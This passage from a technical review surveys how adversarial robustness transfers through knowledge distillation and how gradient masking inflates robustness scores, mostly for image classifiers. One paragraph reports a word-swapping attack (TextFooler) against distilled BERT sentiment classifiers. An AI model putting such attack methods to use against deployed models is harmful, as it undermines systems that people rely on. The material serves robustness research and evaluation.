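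Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, measured this on CIFAR-10 using 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their ordinary teacher, a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, classified 94.75% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under attack. A student with the same architecture, distilled at T = 30, reached 94.92% and 0.0%. A smaller student, a MobileNetV2 with 2.3 million weights, reached 93.53% and 0.0%. PGD succeeded on practically every image, so saturation evidently did not stop it, although it had stopped FGSM.

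### Soft labels from a robust teacher

Goldblum and colleagues then kept the loss the same and changed only the teacher. The students still trained only on unaltered images. TRADES, in the last row, is a variant of adversarial training that penalises any difference between a network's outputs on an image and on its adversarial version.

| Teacher | Teacher: clean / robust | Student | Student: clean / robust |
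|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% / 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% / 40.13% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 76.54% / 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41% / 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% / 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% / 21.69% |

The two students of the ResNet-18 kept 90% and 86% of its robust accuracy. The WideResNets, which have about 46 million weights, were more robust, but their students kept a much smaller share of their robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, a WideResNet with 28.36% robust accuracy produced a student with 1.30%.

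The clean accuracies suggest a reason. The student in the third row beat its teacher by eight points on unaltered images, although the teacher's outputs were its only training signal. This is probably because the large teacher fits its training images so well that its soft labels there are almost hard labels, and the student learns from them much as it would from ordinary labels. Another experiment by Goldblum and colleagues supports this explanation. They mixed hard labels into the loss for the ResNet-18's MobileNetV2 student, using the weight λ from the standard distillation loss. With soft labels only (λ = 1), robust accuracy was 38.21%. It fell to 28.36% at λ = 0.99, 9.65% at λ = 0.95 and 2.73% at λ = 0.5, while clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to about 92%. Temperature mattered far less, and values from 10 to 100 all gave a robust accuracy of about 38.5%.

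The label weight also helps to explain why two papers disagree. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. Shao, Yi and colleagues gave hard and soft labels equal weight, and their MobileNetV2 student of a TRADES WideResNet had 5.97% robust accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues used no hard labels and report that a student can inherit a large amount of robustness.

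This loss controls the student only at the training images, but more training points leave smaller gaps between them. In Goldblum and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy was 32.05% without data augmentation. Random flips and crops, which give the student more points at which to match the teacher, raised it to 38.21%. Adding adversarial examples made against the teacher brought no significant further gain (38.33%).

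These robust accuracies are only upper bounds, because 20 steps of PGD can miss adversarial examples that a different start, loss or search would find. A stronger attack usually lowers the figure by a few points, even for models trained with ordinary adversarial training. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES and measured 50.83% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and 47.63% under AutoAttack. Goldblum and colleagues report only the 20-step figure for the students in the table.

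In language models, the same design has transferred almost no robustness. *RoSearch* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2021) distilled the language model BERT into a small classifier for the sentiment dataset SST-2, then attacked it with TextFooler, which swaps words in the input. Under attack, the student of an ordinary BERT was 7.1% accurate, and the student of an adversarially trained BERT was 7.3% accurate. The adversarially trained teacher had little robustness to transfer, since it was only 21.3% accurate under attack itself.

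### Matching the teacher's gradients

If agreement at a point is too little, the loss can also ask for agreement on the slope there. Shao and colleagues call their version knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA):

loss = λ₁ · CE(y, p_student(x)) + λ₂ · T² · KL(p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x)) + λ₃ · ‖∇ₓCE(y, p_student(x)) − ∇ₓCE(y, p_teacher(x))‖₂

The third term makes the student's loss respond to very small changes in each pixel as the teacher's loss does. It doesn't constrain curvature, so the two gradients can match at x but differ well before the perturbation reaches the attacker's limit. Training needs no adversarial examples, so it takes much less compute than adversarial training.

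Shao and colleagues prove a theorem about this loss. Suppose that no change of size up to δ alters the teacher's prediction on any image in the dataset. Then, under two assumptions, no such change alters the student's prediction either. The first assumption is that the student is "perfect", meaning that its loss is exactly zero on every image. The second is local linearity, meaning that the networks are linear functions of the pixels within a distance δ of each image.

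The proof uses the zero loss to show that the student and teacher have equal outputs and equal loss gradients at x. From this, Shao and colleagues conclude that the two networks' logits have the same slopes. Two linear functions with the same value and slope at x are identical across the region, so the student predicts whatever the teacher predicts there.

The perfect-student assumption conflicts with a step in the middle of this argument. The loss includes the cross-entropy with the hard label, which a perfect student can reduce to zero only by giving the correct class a probability of exactly 1. The loss gradient is then zero for both networks, as it is for a saturated network, whatever the slopes of their logits. The proof excludes this case by requiring the probabilities to differ from the hard label, but a perfect student's probabilities must equal it.

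Setting λ₁ to zero would remove the contradiction, but the student could still match the teacher's loss gradient without being as robust. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logit slopes, Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · ∇ₓzᵢ, and different slopes can have the same sum. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct, so the weights are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that, in some direction, the student's slope is higher than the teacher's by 1 for the second class and lower by 3 for the third. The sum changes by 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0, so the loss gradients still match in that direction, but the second class catches up with the first sooner in the student than in the teacher. Matching loss gradients rules this out only when there are two classes, because the loss gradient then fixes the slope of the margin between them.

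Local linearity also fails in practice. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Shao and colleagues measured the largest gap between the cross-entropy and its linear prediction within 8/255 of the image. The gap averaged 21.7 for an ordinary MobileNetV2, 10.3 for a student trained with soft and hard labels, and 4.9 for a KDIGA student. A cross-entropy of 4.9 means that the correct class has a probability of 0.7%, so even the smallest average gap is large enough to allow a misclassification that the slope at x does not predict.

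They also derive a bound that needs neither assumption. At any point within the limit, the difference between the student's loss and the teacher's is at most the sum of the two departures from linearity, both losses at x, and a term for the mismatch between the gradients. One of the departures is 4.9, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee a correct prediction. But the bound ranks the methods sensibly, since students with smaller terms were generally more robust.

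The CIFAR-10 results show how far the theorem is from practice. The teacher is a TRADES WideResNet, the students are MobileNetV2s, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

| Limit | Teacher | Student, soft and hard labels | Student, KDIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 84.92% | 92.56% | 93.03% |
| 1/255 | 82.36% | 42.74% | 60.68% |
| 4/255 | 72.28% | 12.55% | 30.16% |
| 8/255 | 56.68% | 5.97% | 17.81% |

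Gradient matching triples the robust accuracy at 8/255 without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. But the student keeps 74% of the teacher's robust accuracy at 1/255 and only 31% at 8/255, as expected when the loss controls the slope at a single point.

Shao and colleagues also tested their ImageNet models with AutoAttack, and accuracy was much lower than under 40-step PGD. With a limit of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), their adversarially trained ResNet-50 teacher scored 49.0% under PGD and 30.0% under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 student fell from 9.2% to 3.9%, and a vision transformer fine-tuned with KDIGA from a pre-trained model fell from 11.1% to 1.1%.

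Some students were more robust than their teachers, so inheritance cannot explain all of their robustness. One ResNet-18 student had 25.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 0.003, while its teacher, an ordinary vision transformer, had 6.0%. Perhaps the gradient term works partly as a smoothness penalty. A teacher that is confident on its training images has small loss gradients there, and a student that copies those gradients will have small ones too. Small gradients at the data are also a symptom of gradient masking, so PGD results for such students need more checking than usual.

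### Matching the teacher's features

A related loss compares internal features, the numbers that a hidden layer computes, which I write as h:

loss = CE(y, p_student(x)) + β · ‖h_student(x) − h_teacher(x)‖²

Matching the teacher's hidden-layer features constrains the student more tightly at x than matching ten probabilities does, because a hidden layer may have hundreds of values. It still doesn't constrain the features at a nearby point x′ unless the designer adds adversarial examples to the training.

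Information Bottleneck Distillation, a method by Kuang and colleagues, matches features on adversarial examples and uses learned weights to determine which teacher layer guides which student layer. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, reproduced it with a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured 83.25% clean accuracy and 51.81% under AutoAttack. Adding an ordinary teacher for the unaltered images raised clean accuracy to 84.02% and left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged at 51.89%. The layer weights seem unimportant for the original method, which scored 51.93% under AutoAttack without them. Since the same loss also trains the student's predictions on adversarial examples, these results cannot be attributed to feature matching alone.

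Student size had a much larger effect. In the same experiments, a student with 1 million weights reached 44.29% under AutoAttack and one with 21 million reached 53.52%.

### Teachers borrowed from another task

A robust teacher for the student's own task may not exist, or may be too expensive to train. The usual substitute is a transferred teacher: a robust model from another dataset, with a new last layer for the new classes. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, measured how much robustness survives this change, before any distillation. They froze all the other layers at their robust values θ* and trained only the last layer's weights w, on unaltered images:

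minimise over w: CE(y, softmax(w · h(x; θ*)))

The frozen features limit how far an attacker can move h, but this loss does not train the new layer to be robust to the remaining movement.

A robust CIFAR-100 network transferred to CIFAR-10 had 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a limit of 8/255, compared with 87.25% and 45.84% for a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Robustness transfers better when the source and target data are similar. When Shafahi and colleagues trained a source network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes, adding a new last layer for the same classes gave 25.16% robust accuracy, compared with 15.86% for the other half.

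A robust ImageNet network transferred to CIFAR-10 did better on unaltered images, with 88.33% accuracy, and had 22.66% accuracy under PGD at a smaller perturbation limit of 5/255. Adversarial training from scratch, with the same architecture and limit, gave 53.11% under PGD. The transferred model compared best when there were very few training images per class, beating adversarial training on both clean and PGD accuracy.

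Whether robustness survives new training depends heavily on how much of the network is retrained. Shafahi and colleagues divided a robust network into 17 blocks and retrained progressively more of them on unaltered images, starting from the output end. Robust accuracy held steady or rose slightly when they retrained only the last block or two, but dropped suddenly when they retrained more. Ordinary fine-tuning of a whole robust model can therefore remove the robustness for which it was chosen as a teacher.

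Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, go on to distil such a teacher. Their method, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM), replaces the last layer of a robust model, trains that layer briefly on the new task, then freezes everything. The student trains on unaltered images with

loss = CE(y, p_student(x)) + λ_adv · L_adv + λ_diff · ‖J_student − J_teacher‖²

J is the gradient of each network's cross-entropy with respect to the image. L_adv comes from a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the teacher's gradients from the student's while the student learns to produce gradients that the discriminator mistakes for the teacher's. "Adversarial" in the method's name refers to this competition, and the training uses no adversarial examples. The teacher and student can take images of different sizes. To use a teacher trained on greyscale MNIST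 digits for a CIFAR-10 student, Chan and colleagues average the three colour channels and resize the image. Both operations are linear, so the gradient can pass back through them to the original pixels.

Like KDIGA, IGAM constrains the slope only at the training images, and here the slope comes from a teacher whose last layer was never trained on attacked images. Chan and colleagues report that some students came close to adversarial training in robustness, and that students exceeded their teachers in both clean and robust accuracy. This excess must come from something other than the teacher's robustness, as with Shao and colleagues' students. Chan and colleagues released their code and models, so others can test the same students.

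*Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) changes the architecture instead of the task and transfers robustness through the teacher's internal representation. On Restricted-ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet, training was about 18 times faster than adversarial training, but accuracy was about 6% lower on unaltered images and about 12% lower on adversarial ones.

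### Adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation gives up the saving in time and brings the attack into training. Goldblum and colleagues' version, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), first uses PGD to look for the point x′ within ε of x where the student's cross-entropy is highest. The student then learns from

loss = λ · T² · KL(p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x′)) + (1 − λ) · CE(y, p_student(x))

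The loss trains the student to give the same answer at x′, the perturbed input that PGD finds, as the teacher gives at x. PGD runs again at every training step, so x′ moves as the student changes, and the loss applies wherever in the neighbourhood the student is currently weakest. The loss does not constrain the student at points that PGD misses, or on changes that are larger than ε or measured by another distance.

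A MobileNetV2 student trained by ARD with a TRADES WideResNet teacher reached 82.63% clean accuracy and 50.42% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training without a teacher gave the MobileNetV2 80.50% and 46.90%, and distillation from the same teacher using soft labels on unaltered images gave it 21.69% under PGD. ARD and adversarial training each took 41 hours on one graphics card, while distillation on unaltered images took 5. A faster version of ARD, which reuses each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the weights, also took about 5 hours and reached 37.07% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the ARD student's robust accuracy was 27.64%, close to the teacher's 28.36%.

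A student inherits only part of its robustness from its teacher. The formula uses the teacher's output on the unaltered image, so it doesn't take into account how the teacher behaves under attack. When Goldblum and colleagues used ARD with an ordinary ResNet-18 as the teacher, the MobileNetV2 student still reached 44.61% robust accuracy. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, it reached 50.22%. Most of the robustness therefore comes from training on adversarial examples, and the robust teacher adds about six points, presumably through better soft labels. The student can also be more robust than its teacher. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 44.46% robust accuracy, and an ARD student with the same architecture had 51.21%.

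The label weight matters here too. Shao and colleagues ran ARD with equal weight on hard and soft labels and got 91.65% clean accuracy but only 20.73% robust accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues had used ARD with the same kinds of teacher and student and got 50.42% robust accuracy. The difference of about 30 points is largely due to the label weight. Adding gradient matching at the adversarial examples raised Shao and colleagues' robust accuracy to 27.50%.

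Later methods change the search for x′ or the teacher's part in the loss. RSLAD uses the teacher's soft labels in the search, while AdaAD looks for the point where the student's and teacher's outputs differ most. Li and colleagues search for two points at once, one where the student does badly and another where the teacher gives the correct class at least as high a probability as it does on the unaltered image. The student then learns from the teacher's outputs at both.

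### Why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

Much better teachers are available now than in 2019, but using one often makes the student worse. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) used RSLAD to distil robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard into a ResNet-18. Accuracies in the table are under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. "Transfer" is the share of training images for which adversarial examples made against the student also affect the teacher, and "overfitting" is how many points of PGD accuracy the student loses between its best and last epochs.

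| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Transfer | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98% | 0.15 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 68% | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 20% | 5.44 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 15% | 7.01 |

The least robust teacher produced the best student. TRADES without a teacher gave 46.46%, so the last two teachers in the table made their students worse. The smallest teacher produced the weakest student, which does not fit the explanation in earlier work that the size gap between teacher and student is to blame.

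Lee and Chung's explanation starts with the adversarial examples that transfer from student to teacher. Let δ_S be the change that an attack on the student finds, and δ_T the change that an attack on the teacher finds. An image counts as transferable if

KL(p_teacher(x + δ_S) ‖ p_teacher(x)) ≥ KL(p_teacher(x + δ_S) ‖ p_teacher(x + δ_T))

In other words, an image is transferable if the student's adversarial example moves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under an attack on the teacher itself as to its output on the unaltered image. The teacher need not misclassify the image. If an image is not transferable, the teacher still gives the correct class a probability near 1, so its soft label is nearly a hard one. The student then trains much as it would without a teacher and overfits, with robust accuracy that keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images.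 To test the role of confidence, Lee and Chung gradually mixed true labels into a good teacher's outputs, and the student's predictions under attack became steadily less stable. Goldblum and colleagues saw a similar effect when they lowered λ.

One remedy weights each training image by the entropy (uncertainty) of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example. With the 73.71% teacher, it raised the ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy to 50.34%. Six earlier distillation methods scored between 41.66% and 44.94%, all below TRADES.

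In a follow-up, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) looked for the cause of the mismatch. They trained 60 ResNet-18s by six methods, and all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack, even at their best epochs. For the larger WideResNet-34-10, the number was 1,559. They call such images robustly unlearnable for that architecture. A large teacher can be confident about a small student's unlearnable images because it uses features that the student cannot represent.

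Lee and Chung prove this in a simplified setting with two classes and a two-layer student. Each image has one patch that carries the class signal and other patches of pure noise. In a few images, the signal lies along a feature that the student is assumed to be unable to detect. If the teacher is confident on those images, the student can only reduce its loss by memorising their noise, which an attacker can then exploit. The student's error under attack on new images stays near or above one half. If the teacher is uncertain on those images, the student has no such incentive to memorise, and the error tends to zero. Both teachers are themselves robust. Although the proof assumes that the student cannot detect the feature, experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. As Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the training images with unlearnable ones, the student of a confident teacher got steadily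 worse under attack, while the student of an uncertain teacher did not.

They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. On the unlearnable images, the first teacher's predictions had an average entropy of 0.059 and the second's 1.882, out of a maximum of 2.303 for ten classes. Students of the first, more confident teacher averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, and students of the second averaged 50.59%. With either teacher, the best and worst methods were only four to six points apart, so the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. Part of the gap between the teachers comes from measuring at the last epoch, when the confident teacher's students had fallen 7.23 points from their peak and the other teacher's students only 0.53.

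### What a teacher adds today

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Squeeze training is a form of adversarial training that also uses low-loss points near each image. Li and colleagues used it to train their teacher as well.

| Method | Li and colleagues | Lee and Chung (2025), 73.71% teacher | Lee and Chung (2025), less confident teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 48.04% | 40.85% | 40.85% |
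| TRADES, no teacher | 47.63% | 46.46% | 46.46% |
| Squeeze training, no teacher | 50.01% | – | – |
| ARD | 50.01% | 41.66% | 48.78% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 44.42% | 50.58% |
| AdaAD | 52.02% | 44.55% | 52.43% |
| The paper's own method | 52.46% | 50.34% | 52.69% |

The two papers' results for plain adversarial training differ by seven points, perhaps because the longer runs overfit, so only results in the same column can be safely compared. In Li and colleagues' October 2026 results, the best student beats the best baseline without a teacher by 2.45 points, and ARD only equals that baseline. A teacher makes a small network more robust by only a few points, and a badly matched teacher can reduce robustness by more than that.

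Some recent papers cannot be placed in this table. *CIARD* (2025), a method with one ordinary and one robust teacher, reports 88.87% clean accuracy and 51.70% under 20-step PGD for a ResNet-18, but its main results do not include AutoAttack. It also reports 80.03% under Square Attack, a black-box attack, with only 100 queries per image. Because this result is 28 points above the PGD figure, it is weak evidence of robustness.

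### Attacks on each design

Only training on soft labels from an ordinary teacher has clearly been tested with adaptive attacks, since Carlini and Wagner designed theirs with defensive distillation in mind. Goldblum and colleagues relied on 20-step PGD to test training on soft labels from a robust teacher. Shao and colleagues tested KDIGA with PGD and AutoAttack, neither of which targets the curvature that gradient matching leaves unconstrained. Shafahi and colleagues tested their transferred models with 20-step PGD, using both cross-entropy loss and Carlini and Wagner's margin loss.

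Researchers have tested adversarially distilled students against a wider range of attacks, though these too are standard. When Goldblum and colleagues ran PGD on the student that had scored 50.42%, it scored 49.98% with 1,000 steps and 50.30% with 20 steps and 100 random restarts. Lee and Chung's 2025 paper adds three black-box attacks that use up to 40,000 queries per image. Their student, trained with a 63.38% teacher, scored 55.47% under the strongest of these and 50.35% under AutoAttack. The corresponding scores for the ARD student were 46.42% and 40.79%. For both students, AutoAttack, which mostly uses gradients, found more adversarial examples than the black-box attacks did, as one would expect if the gradients are informative.

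## How can a distilled or adapted model mask its gradients by accident?

Defensive distillation masked its gradients because it changed the temperature at the end of training. Gradients can also become useless at a constant temperature because of the adversarial examples in the training data, the labels, or a loss that constrains the model only at isolated points. Most of the clear experimental evidence comes from models trained without a teacher, so applying it to distilled students is partly inference.

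### Single-step adversarial examples in training

Tramèr and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network trained on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. Such training minimises L(x_step, y), where x_step is the point reached by one step along the model's own gradient. Training can lower this loss either by removing the adversarial examples around x or by making the loss curve so sharply near x that the step ends at a harmless point. The objective does not distinguish between these outcomes. Tramèr and colleagues compare the second to reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal objective in a way that its designer did not intend.

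They found that the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss an iterative attack could find on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. They then tried moving each pixel up or down at random by half the limit before taking the single gradient step. This raised the adversarially trained network's error rate from 26.6% under the plain one-step attack to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random move reached only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first move than the gradient at the image.

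Adding the random move to training does not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained on these randomised one-step examples classified more than 90% of them correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from 20-step PGD. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), the masking develops during training. FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD does early on, and the sharp curvature appears later.

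A student could learn the same shortcut if its designer replaced the PGD search in adversarial distillation with one step to save time. The main term of the loss would be

KL(p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x_step))

The student's own gradient determines x_step, so the student can also lower this term by curving its loss surface near x. A robust teacher doesn't prevent that, because its output on x is only a fixed target. Taking some of the adversarial examples from other, fixed models reduces the benefit of curving the loss, since the student can't change those examples. When Tramèr and colleagues did this with two fixed models, the one-step attack's loss rose from 7% to 13% of the iterative attack's, and with three it rose to 18%. They tested ordinary classifiers, so their results count against one-step distillation only to the extent that its loss is similar to theirs. ARD's multi-step search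 makes it harder for the student to learn to mask its gradients this way.

### Smoothed labels

Gradient masking caused by one-step training alone usually fails against PGD. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) shows that label smoothing can make this masking much harder to detect. For N classes and a smoothing factor δ, a smoothed label gives the correct class a probability of 1 − δ and each other class δ/(N − 1).

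A network can always lower its loss on a hard label by making the correct logit larger, but its loss on a smoothed label is lowest when the correct logit leads the others by ln((1 − δ)(N − 1)/δ). For ten classes and δ = 0.75, the lead is only ln 3, about 1.1. If a network fits such labels on and around its training images, its output is nearly flat there.

Naseer and colleagues give a different argument, that smoothing always weakens the training gradient at the logits. This holds while the network is less confident than the smoothed label, but not in general. If the correct class has a probability of 0.99 and δ = 0.5, its logit gradient is −0.01 with the hard label and +0.49 with the smoothed one. Their proof sketch also covers only the logits, not the shape of the loss around an image, so the claim depends on the experiments.

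In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images altered by random noise of up to six times the perturbation limit ε, then one FGSM step, then clipping back to the limit. If the FGSM step has size ε, about two-thirds of the pixels end at the edge of the limit whatever the gradient is, so these images are poor adversarial examples. With hard labels, the network had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Softening the labels by raising δ to 0.75, with no other change, increased that accuracy to about 75%.

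To test whether this robustness was real, Naseer and colleagues built an attack that uses a surrogate model's outputs as well as the target's. The table gives the accuracy of WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Feature scattering and AvMix are published defences that use heavy smoothing, and the margin attack is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's logit-margin loss.

| Training | δ | Unaltered | PGD, 100 steps | Margin attack, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
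|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.5 | 86.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| TRADES | 0.5 | 86.0% | 53.1% | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Feature scattering | 0.5 | 90.0% | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
| AvMix | 0.5–0.7 | 93.2% | 70.4% | 59.7% | 46.4% |
| One step with large noise | 0.75 | 93.4% | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the guided attack left the last three with less than 2% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of adversarial training and TRADES, which use multi-step attacks in training, by only one or two points despite the smoothing. Smoothed labels therefore caused serious masking when combined with weak adversarial examples, but hardly any with strong ones.

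The margin attack's advantage on the last three rows suggests part of the reason. When a network outputs 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each of nine others, the cross-entropy gradient at the logits is −0.75 for the correct class and +0.083 for each wrong one. These values are far from zero, unlike those of a saturated softmax. But an attack that follows this gradient gives all nine wrong classes equal weight, although raising one would be enough. This would be a greater handicap with 99 wrong classes, and on CIFAR-100 the margin attack's lead over PGD on the one-step network grew from 8 points to 14.

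A teacher's soft labels resemble smoothed labels only if the teacher is uncertain at temperature 1. A high training temperature doesn't have the same effect. The teacher and student share it, so a student that matches the teacher's logits is as confident as the teacher once the temperature returns to 1. But robust teachers can be very uncertain. On the images that Lee and Chung call robustly unlearnable, their less confident teacher had an average entropy of 1.88, slightly more than a smoothed label with δ = 0.5 for ten classes (1.79).

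Soft labels alone have not reliably stopped PGD. PGD reduced the accuracy of Goldblum and colleagues' students of an ordinary teacher to 0.0%, and that of other researchers' later student of a robust WideResNet to 0.12%. Goldblum and colleagues' students of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept most of their teacher's accuracy under PGD, but they may have inherited real robustness from it. A student trained with both an uncertain teacher and single-step adversarial examples would be more suspect, because Naseer and colleagues' masked network had both ingredients.

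### Matching a teacher only at the training images

Gradient matching, as in KDIGA, gives the student the teacher's slope at each training image. A one-dimensional example shows how little this can fix. Let d be the change to a single pixel, in units of 1/255 with a limit of 8, and let m(d) be the correct class's logit minus the only other class's logit. The prediction is wrong where m is negative. Suppose that

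teacher: m(d) = 4 − 0.1d

student: m(d) = 4 − 0.1d + 0.1d³

At d = 0 the teacher and the student both have a margin of 4 and a slope of −0.1, so every term in the loss that compares them is zero. Their curvature is also the same there. The teacher's margin stays between 3.2 and 4.8 over the whole permitted range, so no attack can succeed against it. The student's margin drops below zero at d ≈ −3.5.

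The slope at d = 0 suggests that an attacker would need to move 40 units to the right to change the prediction. FGSM moves right as far as the limit allows, to d = 8, where the student's margin is 54.4. PGD, starting from the unaltered pixel with steps of 2, moves to d = 2, where the slope of +1.1 sends it back to 0, and the cycle repeats. The margin has a shallow local minimum near d = 0.6, and extra steps only keep the attack near it. Random starts help here, since about two-thirds of them lead to the adversarial region, but in an image with thousands of pixel values, a few random starts explore much less of the neighbourhood.

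Nothing in the loss produces the cubic term, and training may not lead a real student to learn one. Shao and colleagues' experiments do not show how often gradient matching leads to masking. Their fine-tuned vision transformer lost most of its PGD accuracy under AutoAttack, which is consistent with masking. But their adversarially trained teacher also lost 19 points, so at least some of the drop is probably due to AutoAttack being a stronger attack.

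Matching features at training images leaves the same freedom. *MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) trained a student to reproduce the teacher's pattern of largest activations, one from each channel (feature map) of a convolutional layer. It used mixup images, which are weighted averages of two photographs, with their labels averaged in the same proportion. The student's training used no adversarial examples, yet a WideResNet-34-10 reached 90.76% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 53.93% under AutoAttack. With TRADES, the same architecture reached 84.92% and 53.08%.

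Masking may be occurring here, since the loss applies only at the mixup images, and mixup and soft labels both tend to flatten a network's outputs. Awais and colleagues give a theorem that bounds the student's adversarial loss by its loss on mixup images, but it is too narrow to rule out masking. It covers only two classes, and its proof uses a second-order approximation. In the logistic-regression case where the proof begins, the theorem covers only changes up to a size that approaches zero if any training image is nearly perpendicular to the weight vector.

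The attack results, though, look more like those of a robust network. A smaller MixACM student, a WideResNet-16-10, had 47.51% accuracy under 500-step PGD and 60.20% under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so gradients helped the attacker. Its accuracy was 47.31% under AutoAttack's version of PGD with cross-entropy and 43.73% under the version with a loss based on logit gaps. This 3.6-point difference is close to the 2.8 points for an adversarially trained network of the same design. For feature scattering, Naseer and colleagues measured a difference of 15.3 points between the same two attacks.

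Awais and colleagues' own comparison also shows that PGD could expose a weak student in the same setting. The WideResNet-16-10 they distilled from the same teacher with soft labels alone scored 0.12%. However, their evaluation relied on standard attacks, and published re-evaluations of such students with attacks designed for them are hard to find, so masking in MixACM is suspected but not established.

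### A trainable front end on a frozen classifier

The most extreme accidental case comes from adapting a pretrained model, without distillation. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, froze a trained classifier and placed a small convolutional network in front of it. This front end was a denoiser with a skip connection, which adds the input image to the output of the other layers. They trained it on PGD adversarial examples for at most one epoch, at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶, whereas ordinary adversarial training takes dozens of epochs.

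The front end barely altered the images and left accuracy almost unchanged, but it made gradient attacks fail. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 0% under 50-step PGD with five restarts. With the front end, its accuracy was 88% under the same attack and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with several kinds of classifier, including vision transformers. The recipe produced this effect every time.

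None of this robustness was real. Because the front end's output is nearly the same as its input, an attacker can ignore the front end and compute gradients on the classifier alone. Attacking it this way reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 0%, and the black-box Square Attack reduced it to 1%. Standard AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so running the full set of attacks would have revealed the model's weakness.

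AutoAttack did much worse when Boytsov and colleagues put adversarially trained classifiers behind the front ends and combined three of these models in a randomised ensemble. The ensemble picks one model at random for each prediction or gradient calculation. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations limited to 8/255. The adaptive attack creates adversarial examples using the classifiers without their front ends, then transfers them to the complete model.

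| Limit in the classifier's training | Model | Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | With Square Attack added | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Single | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 2/255 | Ensemble | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | Single | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| 4/255 | Ensemble | 90.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | Single | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| 8/255 | Ensemble | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

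For the first ensemble, the 99% confidence intervals are 90.8% ± 2.5 points and 18.2% ± 3.6 points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. Even for the single model, robust accuracy measured with the complete set of attacks was about 26 points too high.

The ensemble scores high because its front ends defeat the gradient attacks and its random choice of model defeats Square Attack. Square Attack changes part of the image at random and keeps the change if the model's scores move towards a wrong answer. In a randomised ensemble, the scores may move because the ensemble picked a different model. Three ordinary ResNet-18s without front ends scored 76% under Square Attack, though PGD reduced them to 2%. AutoAttack's version for randomised models contains only gradient attacks, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add Square Attack. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but an evaluator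 can introduce randomness by mistake. Leaving a PyTorch model in training mode keeps dropout on, which makes the model behave much like a randomised ensemble.

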